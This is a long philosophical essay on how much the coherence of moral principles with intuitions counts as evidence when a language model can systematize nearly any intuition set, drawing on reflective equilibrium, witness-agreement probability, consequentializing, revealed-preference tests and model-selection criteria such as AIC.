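# When AI Can Systematize Any Set of Moral Intuitions: How Much Coherence Counts as Evidence

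## Reflective equilibrium and the argument that easy coherence proves little

Moral philosophers usually begin from moral intuitions, which are judgments about a case or a principle that seem right before anyone applies a theory. They then look for a systematization, a set of principles from which those judgments follow. A view is coherent when its principles and judgments are consistent with each other and with the person's other beliefs, and each lends the others some support. Many philosophers count coherence in a view's favour. It has been hard to achieve because most people's intuitions conflict, and a principle that fits their intuition about one case tends to contradict their intuition about the next.

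A capable language model might, within minutes, produce principles that fit almost any collection of moral intuitions, and might do the same for the opposite collection. If so, coherence between principles and intuitions seems like a weak reason to believe either view. How weak depends on what philosophers thought coherence showed.

### Mutual adjustment

In 1955 Nelson Goodman asked what justifies the rules of logic and gave an answer he admitted was circular. In his view, a rule is sound if it agrees with the inferences people are willing to draw, and an inference is sound if it agrees with the rules. When the two conflict, people give up whichever they are more willing to lose. John Rawls applied this idea to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He used "reflective equilibrium" for the state in which principles and judgments agree after mutual adjustment, and philosophers now also use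 the term for the procedure.

Rawls accepted only "considered" judgments, those a person makes when she is well informed and calm and has nothing to gain from the answer. Even these could be revised. As Carl Knight explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a narrow equilibrium fits principles to a person's initial judgments with minor adjustments. A wide equilibrium requires her to compare many rival principles, consider the arguments for each and check them against what she believes about psychology, persons and society. Most moral philosophers who defend the method defend the wide version.

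Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, follow an imaginary woman called Oona, who wants to know what makes a distribution of wealth just. She starts with six convictions:

- Hard work deserves a reward.
- The state should tax people and companies to give everyone a good life.
- Your parents' identity should not affect your chances.
- Respect for people rules out interfering with their economic choices unless they choose to harm others.
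- Nobody should suffer poverty when there is enough for all.
- The present US economic system is unjust.

On reflection she suspects that envy or ignorance lies behind the last one and sets it aside.

Oona then tries two principles. The first, roughly utilitarian, is that society should maximize total well-being. It fits her views on taxation, parents and poverty, and her belief that nobody is truly responsible for anything, but she would have to abandon desert and non-interference. The second, roughly Rawlsian, is that people should have fair access to advantage and may keep what they deserve under rules that most benefit the worst off. She prefers the second because she trusts her moral convictions more than her metaphysics. To make it fit, she changes "deserves" to "entitles", narrows the purpose of taxation to education and healthcare, permits interference where inequality undermines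 equal opportunity, and exempts poverty that results from free choice.

She ends up with a coherent view, but she has dropped one of her six convictions, reworded four and kept one unchanged. If she had been more attached to her metaphysics, she could have settled on the utilitarian package, which was available throughout and just as coherent.

Philosophers have given several reasons to take the result as support. Rawls thought that justification in ethics could only be a matter of "everything fitting together into one coherent view", because no self-evident premises were available. Knight writes in an encyclopedia entry that someone whose judgments contradict each other, cover few cases and have never been tested against a serious rival is typically less credible than someone who has worked to fix these problems. Norman Daniels, who did most to develop the wide version, argued that fit with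 independent background theories helps to separate real moral principles from generalizations that match our judgments by accident.

Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that a firm conviction has no better standing than fiction until someone shows that it is credible, and he asked whether one coherent set of fictions was supposed to be better than another. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath later strengthened the objection by imagining a person who starts from the judgment that morality requires occasional random killing and still holds it after impeccable reflection. Many defenders of reflective equilibrium have since conceded part of the objection. Baumberger and Brun (2021), in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, require that enough of a person's final commitments have some credibility apart from their coherence. On this more modest account, which Kauppinen and Hirvelä also favour, coherence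 increases the credibility that intuitions already have.

### Witnesses who agree

The amplifying effect is real. C. I. Lewis's classic illustration, from 1946, is of several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Any one report may be weak evidence, but their agreement is strong evidence, because witnesses who were lying or mistaken could have told many different stories and would be unlikely to all tell the same one.

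We can put figures on this with a set-up from Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*. Ten suspects, including Smith, each have a 10% chance of being the criminal. Each witness names the real culprit 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of the nine innocent people at random. If one witness names Smith, the probability that he is guilty rises to 30%. If a second witness independently names him, it rises to 62%, and a third raises it to 86%. If the witnesses are only guessing, so that each names the culprit 10% of the time, the probability stays at 10% however many of them name Smith. If the first witness is 30% accurate but the second and third only repeat what they overheard from the first, the probability stays at 30%.

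So agreement counts as evidence only when the sources each have some credibility of their own and are at least partly independent. Erik Olsson, in the 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, gives the general proof for sources with no credibility. Let A be the story and E₁ and E₂ two reports of it. If neither report alone changes the probability of A, then each report is just as likely when A is false as when it is true. If the reports are also independent of each other once the truth or falsity of A is fixed, their conditional probabilities multiply, so P(A | E₁, E₂) = P(A). Within this framework, the proof rules out Laurence BonJour's 1985 claim that independent agreement can create credibility from nothing.

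Measuring coherence more exactly doesn't help either. Tomoji Shogenji's 1999 measure divides the probability that several statements are all true by the product of their separate probabilities. If the probability that Smith is guilty is 0.1, the statements of two witnesses who both name him score 0.1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1) = 10, whether the witnesses saw the crime or tossed dice. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann also worked on formal models of coherence, and Olsson describes how this research culminated in impossibility results that cast doubt on any measure that would make coherence in itself a sign of truth. Ted Poston, however, regards BonJour's defeat as an artefact of the probabilistic framework that doesn't affect theories of explanatory coherence, and Michael Huemer, who published the first version of the proof, now rejects its conditions.

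It is doubtful that moral intuitions are independent of one another, even before anyone systematizes them. Peter Singer suspected that they derive from discarded religions, warped views of sex and the needs of long-dead societies, and intuitions that share such a source would agree whether or not they were true. Systematizing them can make them less independent still. Suppose I believe that nobody should be very badly off, and I defend that principle by arguing that nobody should be badly off except by choice and that nobody really chooses anything. If my only reason for denying choice is that I want nobody to be badly off, my theory about choice adds no support for the principle. Daniels therefore required background theories to rest on judgments other than the ones that already support the principles.

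Adjusting convictions to fit a principle raises a similar problem. A detective who edits four witness statements until they match cannot then cite their agreement as evidence. Oona may have had good reasons for each of her four changes, and her revised convictions may well be better than the originals. But when she changed a conviction because the principle required it, its agreement with the principle is no further evidence for the principle.

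### The argument from easy coherence

Lewis's reasoning depends on the claim that the witnesses would be very unlikely to agree if they were not telling the truth. If a machine can bring almost any set of moral intuitions into agreement, there is reason to doubt the corresponding claim that intuitions would be very unlikely to agree if they were not true.

1. A finding supports a claim only to the extent that the finding is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false.
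2. The finding in question is that a search has produced principles that cohere with a given set of moral intuitions.
3. A capable language model would produce such principles for almost any set of intuitions, whether or not the set tracks the moral truth.
4. The model's success is therefore almost as probable if the intuitions do not track the truth as if they do.
5. So the model's success gives almost no support to the claim that they do.

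Premise 3 is partly a forecast. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) already treats reflective equilibrium as an optimization problem and runs it on language models, though *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) found contradiction rates from near zero to 78% in models' moral reasoning. The idea of mechanizing the method dates back to at least 1987, when Michael DePaul wrote, as Knight reports in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* (2006), that "perhaps a machine" could carry out the conservative form of the method once the initial judgments were in place. This form revises judgments only to remove inconsistencies, and chooses which ones to revise based on how strongly each was initially held.

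Brandt doubted that intuitions have any initial credibility, but the argument from easy coherence doesn't require that doubt. Someone who accepts the argument can grant intuitions any degree of initial credibility and still deny that fitting them into a coherent system makes them more credible.

Let H be the claim that a certain person's intuitions mostly track the moral truth, and suppose H has a probability of 20%. H is about the reliability of a person's judgment, which could be good or bad, so it avoids a difficulty that Kauppinen and Hirvelä raise: basic moral truths are widely thought to be necessary, and nothing can raise the probability of a necessary truth. The weight of a finding is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the finding if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. Nobody has measured these probabilities for moral systems, so the figures below are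 only illustrations.

| Search | Chance of success if H is true | Chance of success if H is false | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in H after success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, ordinary standard | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 60% |
| AI, ordinary standard | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 20.2% |
| AI, stricter standard | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 71% |
| AI, standard that is merely hard | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 20% |

For the human search, the calculation is (0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 ÷ 0.20, or 60%. For the AI, it is 0.198 ÷ 0.982, or about 20%, which is almost the same as the starting probability of 20%.

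This calculation doesn't depend on how much work the search took. A philosopher might spend thirty years on her system, but if she would have kept amending it until something fitted, whatever her intuitions had been, her chances of success were also close to 0.99 and 0.98. Her success should then raise our confidence in H no more than thirty seconds of computing would. Success in a quick search that could easily have failed would raise it much more. Failure must also count against H. If the human search fails, confidence in H falls from 20% to 10%. Anyone who would dismiss that failure by saying "we just haven't found the right principles yet" is not entitled to raise their confidence to 60% when the search succeeds.

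A stricter standard of success can make success stronger evidence again. We might allow the model no more than five principles and let it override no more than one intuition in twenty. Such limits also guard against overfitting, which means matching data so closely that the result reproduces their errors. In the third row of the table, the stricter standard makes success rarer, and much rarer when H is false, so a success is now stronger evidence than the human one was. In the last row, the standard is equally severe for reliable and unreliable intuitions, so meeting it is no evidence for H. The possibility of failure matters only if failure is more likely when the intuitions are wrong. It also matters that we fix the standard in advance, because someone who chooses it after seeing the system can usually find one that the system meets.

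Even without knowing which intuitions are true, we can learn something about the chance of success when H is false by giving the model a collection of verdicts and then the same collection with every verdict reversed. The two collections cannot both be mostly right, so if the model systematizes both to the same standard, at least one of the successes came from intuitions that do not mostly track the truth.

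### The clever arguer

Eliezer Yudkowsky described a closely related problem in *The Bottom Line* (2007). He imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Signs such as a blue stamp are imperfect clues to which one. A clever arguer sells his services to the box owner who bids more. He writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then fills the space above with every sign that favours box B. A curious inquirer lists the signs on both boxes before writing her estimate, so her conclusion depends on what the signs are. Because the arguer chose his conclusion based on the bids, nothing he wrote above it afterwards could change how accurate it was.

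His post of the following day, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, considers a listener who hears only true statements, but not all of them. A coin favours either heads or tails by two to one, and we do not know which. Someone flips it ten times and tells us that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky answers that the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose what to report. We can calculate it for different speakers. If the speaker picked those three flips before seeing any results, the probability is 89%. If he was reporting every head, the other seven flips were tails and it is 6%. If he was always going to report exactly three heads if he could find them, it is 59%. Give that last speaker a hundred flips to choose from and it drops to 50%, because he could then have found three heads with either coin. A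 model that can search through a vast number of possible principles is in much the same position as the speaker with a hundred flips.

The comparison is imperfect because the arguer hides unfavourable signs, while a person who asks a model to systematize her intuitions can see all of them, including the ones the model overrode. But she does not see how many other sets of principles would have accounted for her intuitions, or how well the model could have accounted for somebody else's.

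Yudkowsky also warned against using the idea to dismiss any argument one dislikes. A blue stamp on box B is still evidence, whoever points it out. *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (dkl9, 2023) adds that many false claims can't be made convincing with ordinary resources, so a convincing case for a conclusion chosen in advance is still some evidence. I think this is correct when the arguer's resources are ordinary, but the more false claims an arguer can make convincing, the closer the likelihood ratio comes to 1.

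### Whether it matters who finds the system

The strongest objection starts from the logical point that whether any set of principles coheres with a person's intuitions does not depend on who looks for one. If a philosopher and a language model arrive at the same five principles for the same intuitions, the principles fit equally well in both cases, so it would be odd to believe them only when they come from the philosopher.

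The objection is right, but it does not make coherence strong evidence. If a model succeeds 98% of the time with unreliable intuitions, then coherent systems exist for at least 98% of unreliable sets. Those systems existed before anyone built the model, but people were slow to find them. The low figure of 0.1 for human success with unreliable intuitions was a guess, and philosophers already had reason to question it. Critics had pointed out since the 1970s that different people can follow Rawls's method faithfully and reach conflicting equilibria. On this view, coherence is weaker evidence for the older human systems as well as for the new ones.

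They need not lose all of it. Suppose that coherent systems exist for 99% of reliable sets of intuitions and 98% of unreliable ones. For the human figures of 0.6 and 0.1 to hold, a philosopher must find an existing system about 61% of the time when the intuitions are reliable and about 10% of the time when they are not. That could be true if morality is fairly simple, because intuitions that track it would fit a few principles that a person can keep in mind, while distorted intuitions would need long lists of exceptions that only a machine would write out. Human limitations would then have filtered out the complicated systems. But if a philosopher is equally likely to find a system in both cases, say half the time, her success raises confidence in H only to 20.2%, the same as the machine's.

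So a defender of the older systems has to argue that the ones people found are simpler, or better in some other way that correlates with truth. She can then look for that quality directly, and a machine-made system that has it deserves the same credit.

### Realists and constructivists

All of this treats coherence as a sign of something else, as a moral realist must. Realists hold that moral facts do not depend on what anyone believes, so a coherent set of beliefs can miss them entirely. Knight suggests that a realist should regard reflective equilibrium as a way of justifying beliefs without guaranteeing their truth, and that it remains reasonable to hold beliefs in equilibrium as long as no alternative is more plausible. Easy coherence makes it harder to show that this last condition is met, because a model can supply many rival systems. If they are equally coherent, something other than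 coherence will have to show that they are less plausible.

A realist might look for support beyond coherence in agreement between different AIs. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research organization Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog concedes that reasoning may only make an AI's beliefs more consistent and leave wrong starting points in place. The essay proposes, with partial credit to Carl Shulman, building AIs that reason in different ways, testing them on questions with checkable answers, and giving weight to the philosophical conclusions on which they converge. Lewis's conditions apply to this agreement too. The essay predicts that AIs will pick up many human intuitions from human data, and to that extent their agreement would not be independent, like that of witnesses who had overheard the same story.

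Constructivists, by contrast, think that reaching equilibrium helps to make a moral view correct. On the version that Kauppinen and Hirvelä attribute to Sharon Street, torture is wrong because the belief that it is wrong belongs to a coherent set of moral beliefs. The ease of reaching equilibrium is then no objection, just as a contract binds people however quickly they sign it. But this view may imply relativism, in which torture is wrong for one person and not for another, and Kauppinen and Hirvelä note that few philosophers are willing to accept that.

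Even for a constructivist, a model's output may settle little. Oona had two coherent systems within reach, and a machine might have offered her eight. If all eight fit her intuitions equally well and nothing else favours one of them, each has a one-in-eight chance of being the one she would end up holding. Knight makes a related point with two packages of principles and judgments that are each coherent but incompatible with each other. A person's belief in one package after full consideration favours it for her, and the coherence of a package that nobody believes is irrelevant.

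Whether a machine can do a person's considering for her depends on which form of reflective equilibrium the constructivist accepts. On the conservative form, her initial commitments fix the outcome, so a machine could work it out. DePaul and Knight both prefer a radical form, in which a new argument, or a film about lives unlike her own, may change her judgments in ways that her initial commitments did not determine. On that form, a machine's system is a proposal, and its coherence shows that she could consistently accept it.

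## Theories that can represent almost any set of choices

Nobody yet knows what share of possible moral outlooks a language model could systematize. But philosophers and economists have long worked with theories that fit almost any set of choices. In both fields we can see exactly why these theories fit so easily, and economists have found a way to correct for it.

### Turning a rule about promises into a ranking

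Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. Its best-known version, utilitarianism, ranks outcomes by total happiness, so it permits people to break a promise whenever doing so would make the world even slightly happier. Many people find that unacceptable. A consequentialist can blame the ranking and offer a different one. To consequentialize a moral theory is to construct a ranking of outcomes on which the acts the theory permits are exactly those with the best outcomes. *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) quotes James Dreier's 1993 recipe for doing this, which is to take the features of an action that are relevant in the original theory and "build them into the consequences".

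Suppose the original theory contains an absolute rule against breaking promises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* uses the example of a man called Abe, and the construction goes roughly like this:

1. **Count the act as part of its outcome.** If the outcome includes only what happens afterwards, a broken promise that upsets nobody makes no difference to it. The consequentializer therefore defines the outcome as everything that would be the case if Abe acted, including the fact that he broke his promise.
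2. **Rank outcomes with broken promises lower.** Because the rule is absolute, the ranking compares broken promises first and uses happiness only to settle ties. For a rule with exceptions, a broken promise would get a limited weight that a large enough benefit could outweigh.
3. **Give each person a separate ranking.** Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Two broken promises are worse than one, so on the ranking so far Abe should break his. Most people who accept the rule think he should keep it. The consequentializer therefore gives Abe a ranking of his own, in which his breaking one promise is worse than two other people breaking theirs.
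4. **Give each moment a separate ranking, if necessary.** Abe might be able to avoid breaking two promises next week by breaking one today. If the rule forbids this too, his ranking today must place today's broken promise below next week's two.

The finished ranking forbids Abe to do exactly what the rule forbids. But the same steps would work for a rule that required people to break every promise they made on a Tuesday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls one shortcut the Footian Procedure, after the philosopher Philippa Foot. It copies the ranking from the verdicts by placing the outcome of every permitted act above the outcome of every forbidden alternative, so the two match.

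Dreier later claimed that "each plausible moral view has a consequentialist extensional equivalent" (quoted in Schroeder 2017, *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*), meaning a consequentialist theory that gives the same verdict on every act. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, also argues that consequentialists can match any plausible rival theory in this way.

Consequentialism's rivals can do the same. On one reading of Kant, right acts are those that show proper respect for humanity. If a Kantian adds that an act shows proper respect if and only if it maximizes pleasure, she has a Kantian theory with all of the utilitarian's verdicts. Someone who thinks right acts are those that God wills can reach the same verdicts by adding that God wills us to maximize pleasure. If all three theories can match any list of verdicts, a match is no reason to prefer one to the others.

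The ranking also doesn't support the verdicts. W. D. Ross argued in 1939 that if we think broken promises are bad, we think so only because it is wrong to break them. A ranking built by the Footian Procedure clearly has this dependence, because it is derived from the verdicts.

Portmore's more demanding Coherentist Procedure begins with separate judgments about which outcomes a person ought to prefer. Suppose a theory requires me to turn my daughter in to the police, but I judge that I ought to prefer the outcome in which I don't. Under the Footian Procedure, I would rank that outcome lower. Under the Coherentist Procedure, I have to give up either the theory's verdict or my judgment about what to prefer. Because the theory can fail to fit my judgments, a successful fit is stronger evidence, provided that judgments about preference don't just repeat judgments about action. The Stanford Encyclopedia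 of Philosophy gives some reason to think they don't. If a stranger can rescue only one of two groups of drowning people, I may think that he ought to save the larger group but that I ought to prefer that he save the smaller one, because my child is in it.

### Verdicts that no single ranking fits

Brown denies that consequentialism can absorb every moral theory. He defines it as the claim that exactly one ranking of possible worlds, the same for everybody, puts the outcomes of the right acts at the top in every situation. The ranking must cover every pair of worlds, and it must be transitive, so that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. He proves that a theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

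- **Agent neutrality:** what it is right to choose from a given set of worlds does not depend on who is choosing. Many people think that I should not violate a right even to prevent you from violating one. Suppose that in one world you violate a right and I don't, and in another I violate one and you don't. On their view I should choose the first world and you should choose the second, so no shared ranking gives both verdicts.
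- **No moral dilemmas:** at least one available act is always right. A theory that absolutely forbids violating rights fails this condition if people sometimes have no option that respects everyone's rights. A ranking of a finite number of worlds always has something at the top.
- **Dominance:** if x is right and y is wrong in one situation, y is never right in any situation where x is available. Brown's example of a theory that fails this is satisficing utilitarianism, on which an act is right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as every alternative. If the options produce 120, 100 and 80 units, 100 is right and 80 is wrong. If we replace the 120 with 60, both 100 and 80 are right. A fixed ranking cannot place 80 below 100 in one case and level with it in the other.

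Consequentializers have a reply to each condition. Abe's personal ranking already gives up agent neutrality. Brown objects that if each person has their own ranking, there is no single thing that everyone ought to maximize. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, argues that consequentialists can forbid such violations and still use a theory of value that is the same for everyone. Dreier dismisses theories with dilemmas as implausible. Martin Peterson would accommodate them with a circular ranking, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so every option is worse than another and all are wrong. But the more kinds of ranking consequentialists allow, the less we learn from a successful fit. Hurley, in *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?*, argues that this problem arises even for the ethics of Kant and Aristotle, because a ranking that omits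 some of the features that matter in these theories gives different verdicts, and one that includes them all is no longer a substantive form of consequentialism.

We can count how much Brown's definition rules out. Suppose there are three options and four situations, one for each pair of options and one with all three available. If at least one option must be right in each situation, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 7 = 189 possible patterns of verdicts. There are only 13 ways to rank three options, allowing ties, so only 13 of the 189 patterns, or about 7%, can come from a single ranking. With four options and every possible choice among them, only 75 of about 26 million patterns can.

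These figures depend on the same options appearing in several situations. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, discuss an example from the economist Amartya Sen. At a dinner party it is rude to take the biggest slice of cake. If there are large, medium and small slices, a guest may take the medium one, but if the large slice is gone, she may take only the small one. No ranking of the three slices fits both verdicts. A ranking could fit both if it treated "medium slice when a large one is available" and "medium slice when it is the largest" as different options. But if every option belongs to only one situation, each of the 189 patterns will fit some ranking, and Dietrich and List call such a ranking "completely uninformative".

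Collections of moral cases often have this defect. One case might concern a judge who could prevent a riot by convicting an innocent man, and another a surgeon who could kill a patient for her organs. The two cases share no options, so a person can rank the surgeon's options in any order, whatever they said about the judge. To test whether their verdicts fit a single ranking, we would have to offer them some of the same options again alongside different alternatives.

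Dietrich and List propose to represent moral theories by the properties that matter in each situation and how those properties weigh against each other. This covers the cake rule, because "the largest slice available" can be one of the properties. Their method could also fit any set of verdicts if it allowed properties such as "being option x in situation K", so they suggest excluding these. The same restriction would make sense for a language model that systematizes intuitions, because a principle that applies only to the surgeon case just restates the verdict on that case.

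### Shoppers who pass by accident

Economists often assume that people buy what they most prefer among the things they can afford. They represent these preferences with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to baskets of goods the shopper likes more. Since nobody can observe this function, economists ask whether any such function would explain a person's purchases.

Sydney Afriat's 1967 result, as presented in *Empirical Revealed Preference* (Crawford and De Rock, 2013), is that a finite record of prices and purchases fits some utility function if and only if it satisfies the generalized axiom of revealed preference. For every basket, the function must rank some other basket higher, since a function that gave every basket the same number would fit any record.

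In plain terms, if a shopper bought basket A when she could have afforded basket B, she has revealed that she likes A at least as much as B. These comparisons can form chains, from A to B and from B to C. The axiom requires that if a chain runs from A to C, she never buys C when A would have cost her less. Suppose she has $12 to spend on apples and bread in each of two weeks:

| | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | What she buys | Cost of the other week's basket |
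|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 5 loaves | $9 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 5 apples, 2 loaves | $9 |

Each week she could have bought the other week's basket and kept $3, so her week 1 purchase suggests she prefers the first basket and her week 2 purchase suggests she prefers the second. No utility function explains both purchases. If she had bought 6 apples and 3 loaves in week 1 and 3 apples and 6 loaves in week 2, she would have passed, because in each week the other basket would have cost $15.

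At these prices, however, the test is hard to fail. A shopper violates the axiom only if she buys fewer than four apples in the week when apples are cheap and fewer than four loaves in the week when bread is cheap. If she divides her money at random, with every division equally likely, each of these happens a third of the time and both happen a ninth of the time. She therefore passes 89% of the time without stable preferences. If she had $30 in week 2, she could not fail at all, because no basket that used up the $30 would have been affordable in week 1.

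In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed checking for this by simulation. His test generates random purchases at the prices and budgets that real shoppers faced and counts how many violate the axiom. If few do, the fact that real shoppers satisfy it is weak evidence that they have stable preferences.

Reinhard Selten's index, from 1991, is the share of real cases that pass a test minus the share of possible behaviour that would pass. If all households pass the apples-and-bread test, the index is 1 − 0.89 = 0.11. If 85% pass, it is −0.04, so households pass less often than random shoppers would. The index approaches 1 only when nearly everyone passes a test that almost no possible behaviour would pass.

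Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, applied Selten's index to real purchases to ask whether a good pass rate should count as a success for economic theory or as a sign that "almost anything goes". In the working-paper version, Beatty and Crawford (2010) describe the data as a large, nationally representative survey that followed Spanish consumers over time and covered a broad range of goods. They concluded that allowing for how easy the test is can radically change our view of how well the theory performs.

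The index and the likelihood ratio measure slightly different things. If 20% of shoppers pass a test that 1% of random choices would pass, the index is only 0.19, although real shoppers pass twenty times as often as random choices would. The index is better for judging how much of people's behaviour a theory accounts for than how much we should learn from a single success.

### Scrambling moral verdicts

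We can score a moral system in the same way. Suppose a woman judges 200 cases on a five-point scale from "required" to "forbidden", and uses each point 40 times. We ask a language model for principles that reproduce her verdicts. Then we shuffle the verdicts among the cases and ask the model to start again, with the same instructions and the same amount of computing. The scrambled baseline is the share of shuffled verdicts that the new principles fit, averaged over many shuffles.

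These numbers are invented. If the model can write any number of principles and exceptions, it might fit 95% of her real verdicts and 90% of the scrambled ones, for a score of 0.05. If it is limited to five short principles, it might fit 80% of the real verdicts and 30% of the scrambled ones, for a score of 0.50. The shorter system gets 40 of her verdicts wrong instead of 10, but it is much better evidence that her verdicts follow a pattern.

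The model has to write new principles for the scrambled verdicts. If we only checked the old principles against them, even a very flexible procedure would do badly, and we would wrongly conclude that its fit to the real verdicts was impressive. The five-point scale also matters because, with only "permitted" and "forbidden" to choose from, the model could match about half of the scrambled verdicts by guessing, so the baseline could not be as low as 30%.

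A high score shows that the verdicts have a pattern, but the pattern might be a prejudice. If a man approves of whatever benefits his own country, one short principle will fit nearly all his verdicts but very few scrambled ones.

### Which random verdicts to use

The score depends heavily on what we count as random, as it does in economics. The random shopper who passed 89% of the time was equally likely to spend any share of her money on apples. Suppose instead that random shoppers always spend at least a third of their money on each good. Then none of them can violate the axiom at these prices, so if every real household passes, the index falls from 0.11 to zero.

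The simplest way to generate random moral verdicts for comparison is to toss a coin for each one, but this can give a positive score to a system that explains almost nothing. If someone forbids 80% of the acts she considers, the principle "everything is forbidden" fits 80% of her verdicts and only half of the coin-toss verdicts, so it scores 0.30. Shuffling her own verdicts among the acts avoids this, because 80% of the shuffled verdicts are still "forbidden" and the principle scores zero.

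But shuffling may still make the test too easy for the system. The shuffled verdicts can include that lying to Ann is wrong and that lying to Ben in otherwise identical circumstances is fine, which hardly anyone believes. Any view that treats like cases alike will have an advantage over such verdicts, even if it is badly mistaken. We could sort the cases into groups of similar ones and shuffle the verdicts between groups, but people disagree about which cases are similar, so whoever sorts them has to take a side. A utilitarian may think that killing someone and letting someone die belong together when the results are the same, while many of her opponents think the difference is one of the most important in ethics.

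Reversing every verdict is a much stricter comparison. If the only verdicts are "permitted" and "forbidden", we can reverse the principles too, and they will fit the reversed verdicts as closely as the original principles fit the original verdicts. Every system therefore scores zero unless we limit the subject matter of the principles as well as their number.

We most want to know how well the procedure fits the verdicts of people who are consistent, thoughtful and wrong. To choose a fair sample of them, we would have to know which outlooks are mistaken and how common each mistake is, and people who disagree about morality will disagree about that too. They can still agree on some comparisons. For example, almost everyone now rejects the outlook of a nineteenth-century slaveholder, so we could compare how well the model fits his verdicts with how well it fits the woman's.

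## A curve through every data point, and the penalty for flexible models

Scrambling a person's verdicts shows how much of a good fit comes from flexibility alone, but it requires rerunning the whole procedure on every shuffle. As a shortcut, statisticians often count a model's degrees of freedom, which are its adjustable parts, and discount its fit a little for each one. Curve-fitting shows why some discount is necessary.

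### A misread spring

Suppose a spring stretches 1 cm for every 100 g hung from it. A student hangs 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 g and writes down 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5 cm. The third reading is a mistake. She does not know the law, and she wants a formula that gives the stretch, y, for any weight, x, in hundreds of grams.

A polynomial will match her readings exactly. Polynomials add up powers of x, each multiplied by a number called a coefficient, and one with n coefficients can pass through any n points as long as no two share the same x. She builds hers one reading at a time. For the reading at x = 3, she starts with (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 4)(x − 5). At each of the other four weights, one of the brackets is zero, so the product is zero. At x = 3 the product is 4, so she divides it by 4 and multiplies by the stretch she recorded. The result equals that stretch at x = 3 and is still zero at the other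 four weights. If she does the same for every reading and adds up the results, she gets a polynomial with five coefficients that passes through all five points, whether or not the readings are correct.

Her polynomial is the true law plus a term that comes from the mistake: y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 4)(x − 5)/4. The extra term is small within the range of her readings but grows quickly beyond it.

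| | Stretch at 300 g | Stretch at 600 g | Stretch at 700 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| True law | 3 cm | 6 cm | 7 cm |
| Best straight line | 3.2 cm | 6.2 cm | 7.2 cm |
| Polynomial through all five readings | 4 cm | 16 cm | 52 cm |

The least-squares straight line is y = x + 0.2. It misses all five readings but predicts far better than the curve that passes through them. It also makes the mistake easy to spot, because the third reading lies 0.8 cm above the line and the other four lie 0.2 cm below it.

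More data would not fix the polynomial. If the student correctly measures 6 cm at 600 g and fits a new polynomial with six coefficients to all six readings, it predicts that 700 g will make the spring 8 cm shorter. This is overfitting, because the polynomial reproduces one small measurement error exactly and the error ruins every prediction.

### Akaike's correction

Philosophers traditionally held that data cannot show what form a curve should take, and that simplicity or a background theory has to settle the matter. In *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994), Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued that the data can help, because of a result that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973. It leads to the Akaike information criterion:

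AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters fitted to the data, and ln is the natural logarithm. L is the likelihood, the probability the model assigns to the observed data when those parameters are at their best-fitting values. A lower AIC is better.

The criterion estimates how well the fitted model would predict new data from the same source. Used alone, ln L overestimates this, because we chose the parameters to fit the old data, including its noise. On Akaike's assumptions, matching that noise raises ln L on the old data by about half a unit per parameter and lowers it on new data by about the same amount, because the noise there is different. With k parameters, ln L therefore overstates the model's success on new data by about k, and ln L − k corrects for this. Multiplying by −2 gives the AIC. Only differences in AIC between models of the same data are meaningful, so the criterion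 can rank models but can't show that any of them is good.

The Bayesian information criterion replaces Akaike's 2k with k ln n, where n is the number of data points, so its penalty is heavier with eight or more data points. It approximates the probability of the data under a model, averaged over the parameter values that seemed possible beforehand. It is therefore better suited to judging which model is more likely to be true, while Akaike's criterion is better suited to making good predictions. Minimum description length favours the theory that gives the shortest description of the data, counting both the theory and any exceptions to it. Dowe, Gardner and Oppy, in *Bayes Not Bust*, defend a closely related measure of simplicity against the one that Forster and Sober took from Akaike.

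### Two theories of twenty verdicts

Suppose a man classifies 20 acts as permitted or forbidden. Theory A has two adjustable clauses and matches 17 of his verdicts. Theory B has twelve and matches all 20. Each theory also has an error rate, the share of verdicts we expect it to get wrong, so k, the number of parameters, is 3 for A and 13 for B.

The best-fitting error rate for A is 3 ÷ 20, or 0.15, so A's likelihood is 0.85¹⁷ × 0.15³ and ln L is −8.45. The best-fitting error rate for B is zero, so B gives the verdicts a probability of 1 and ln L is 0. For comparison, the last row of the table shows the result with no theory, where a coin toss decides each verdict.

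| | k | −2 ln L | AIC | AIC with small-sample correction | Bayesian criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory A | 3 | 16.9 | 22.9 | 24.4 | 25.9 |
| Theory B | 13 | 0 | 26.0 | 86.7 | 38.9 |
| Coin toss | 0 | 27.7 | 27.7 | 27.7 | 27.7 |

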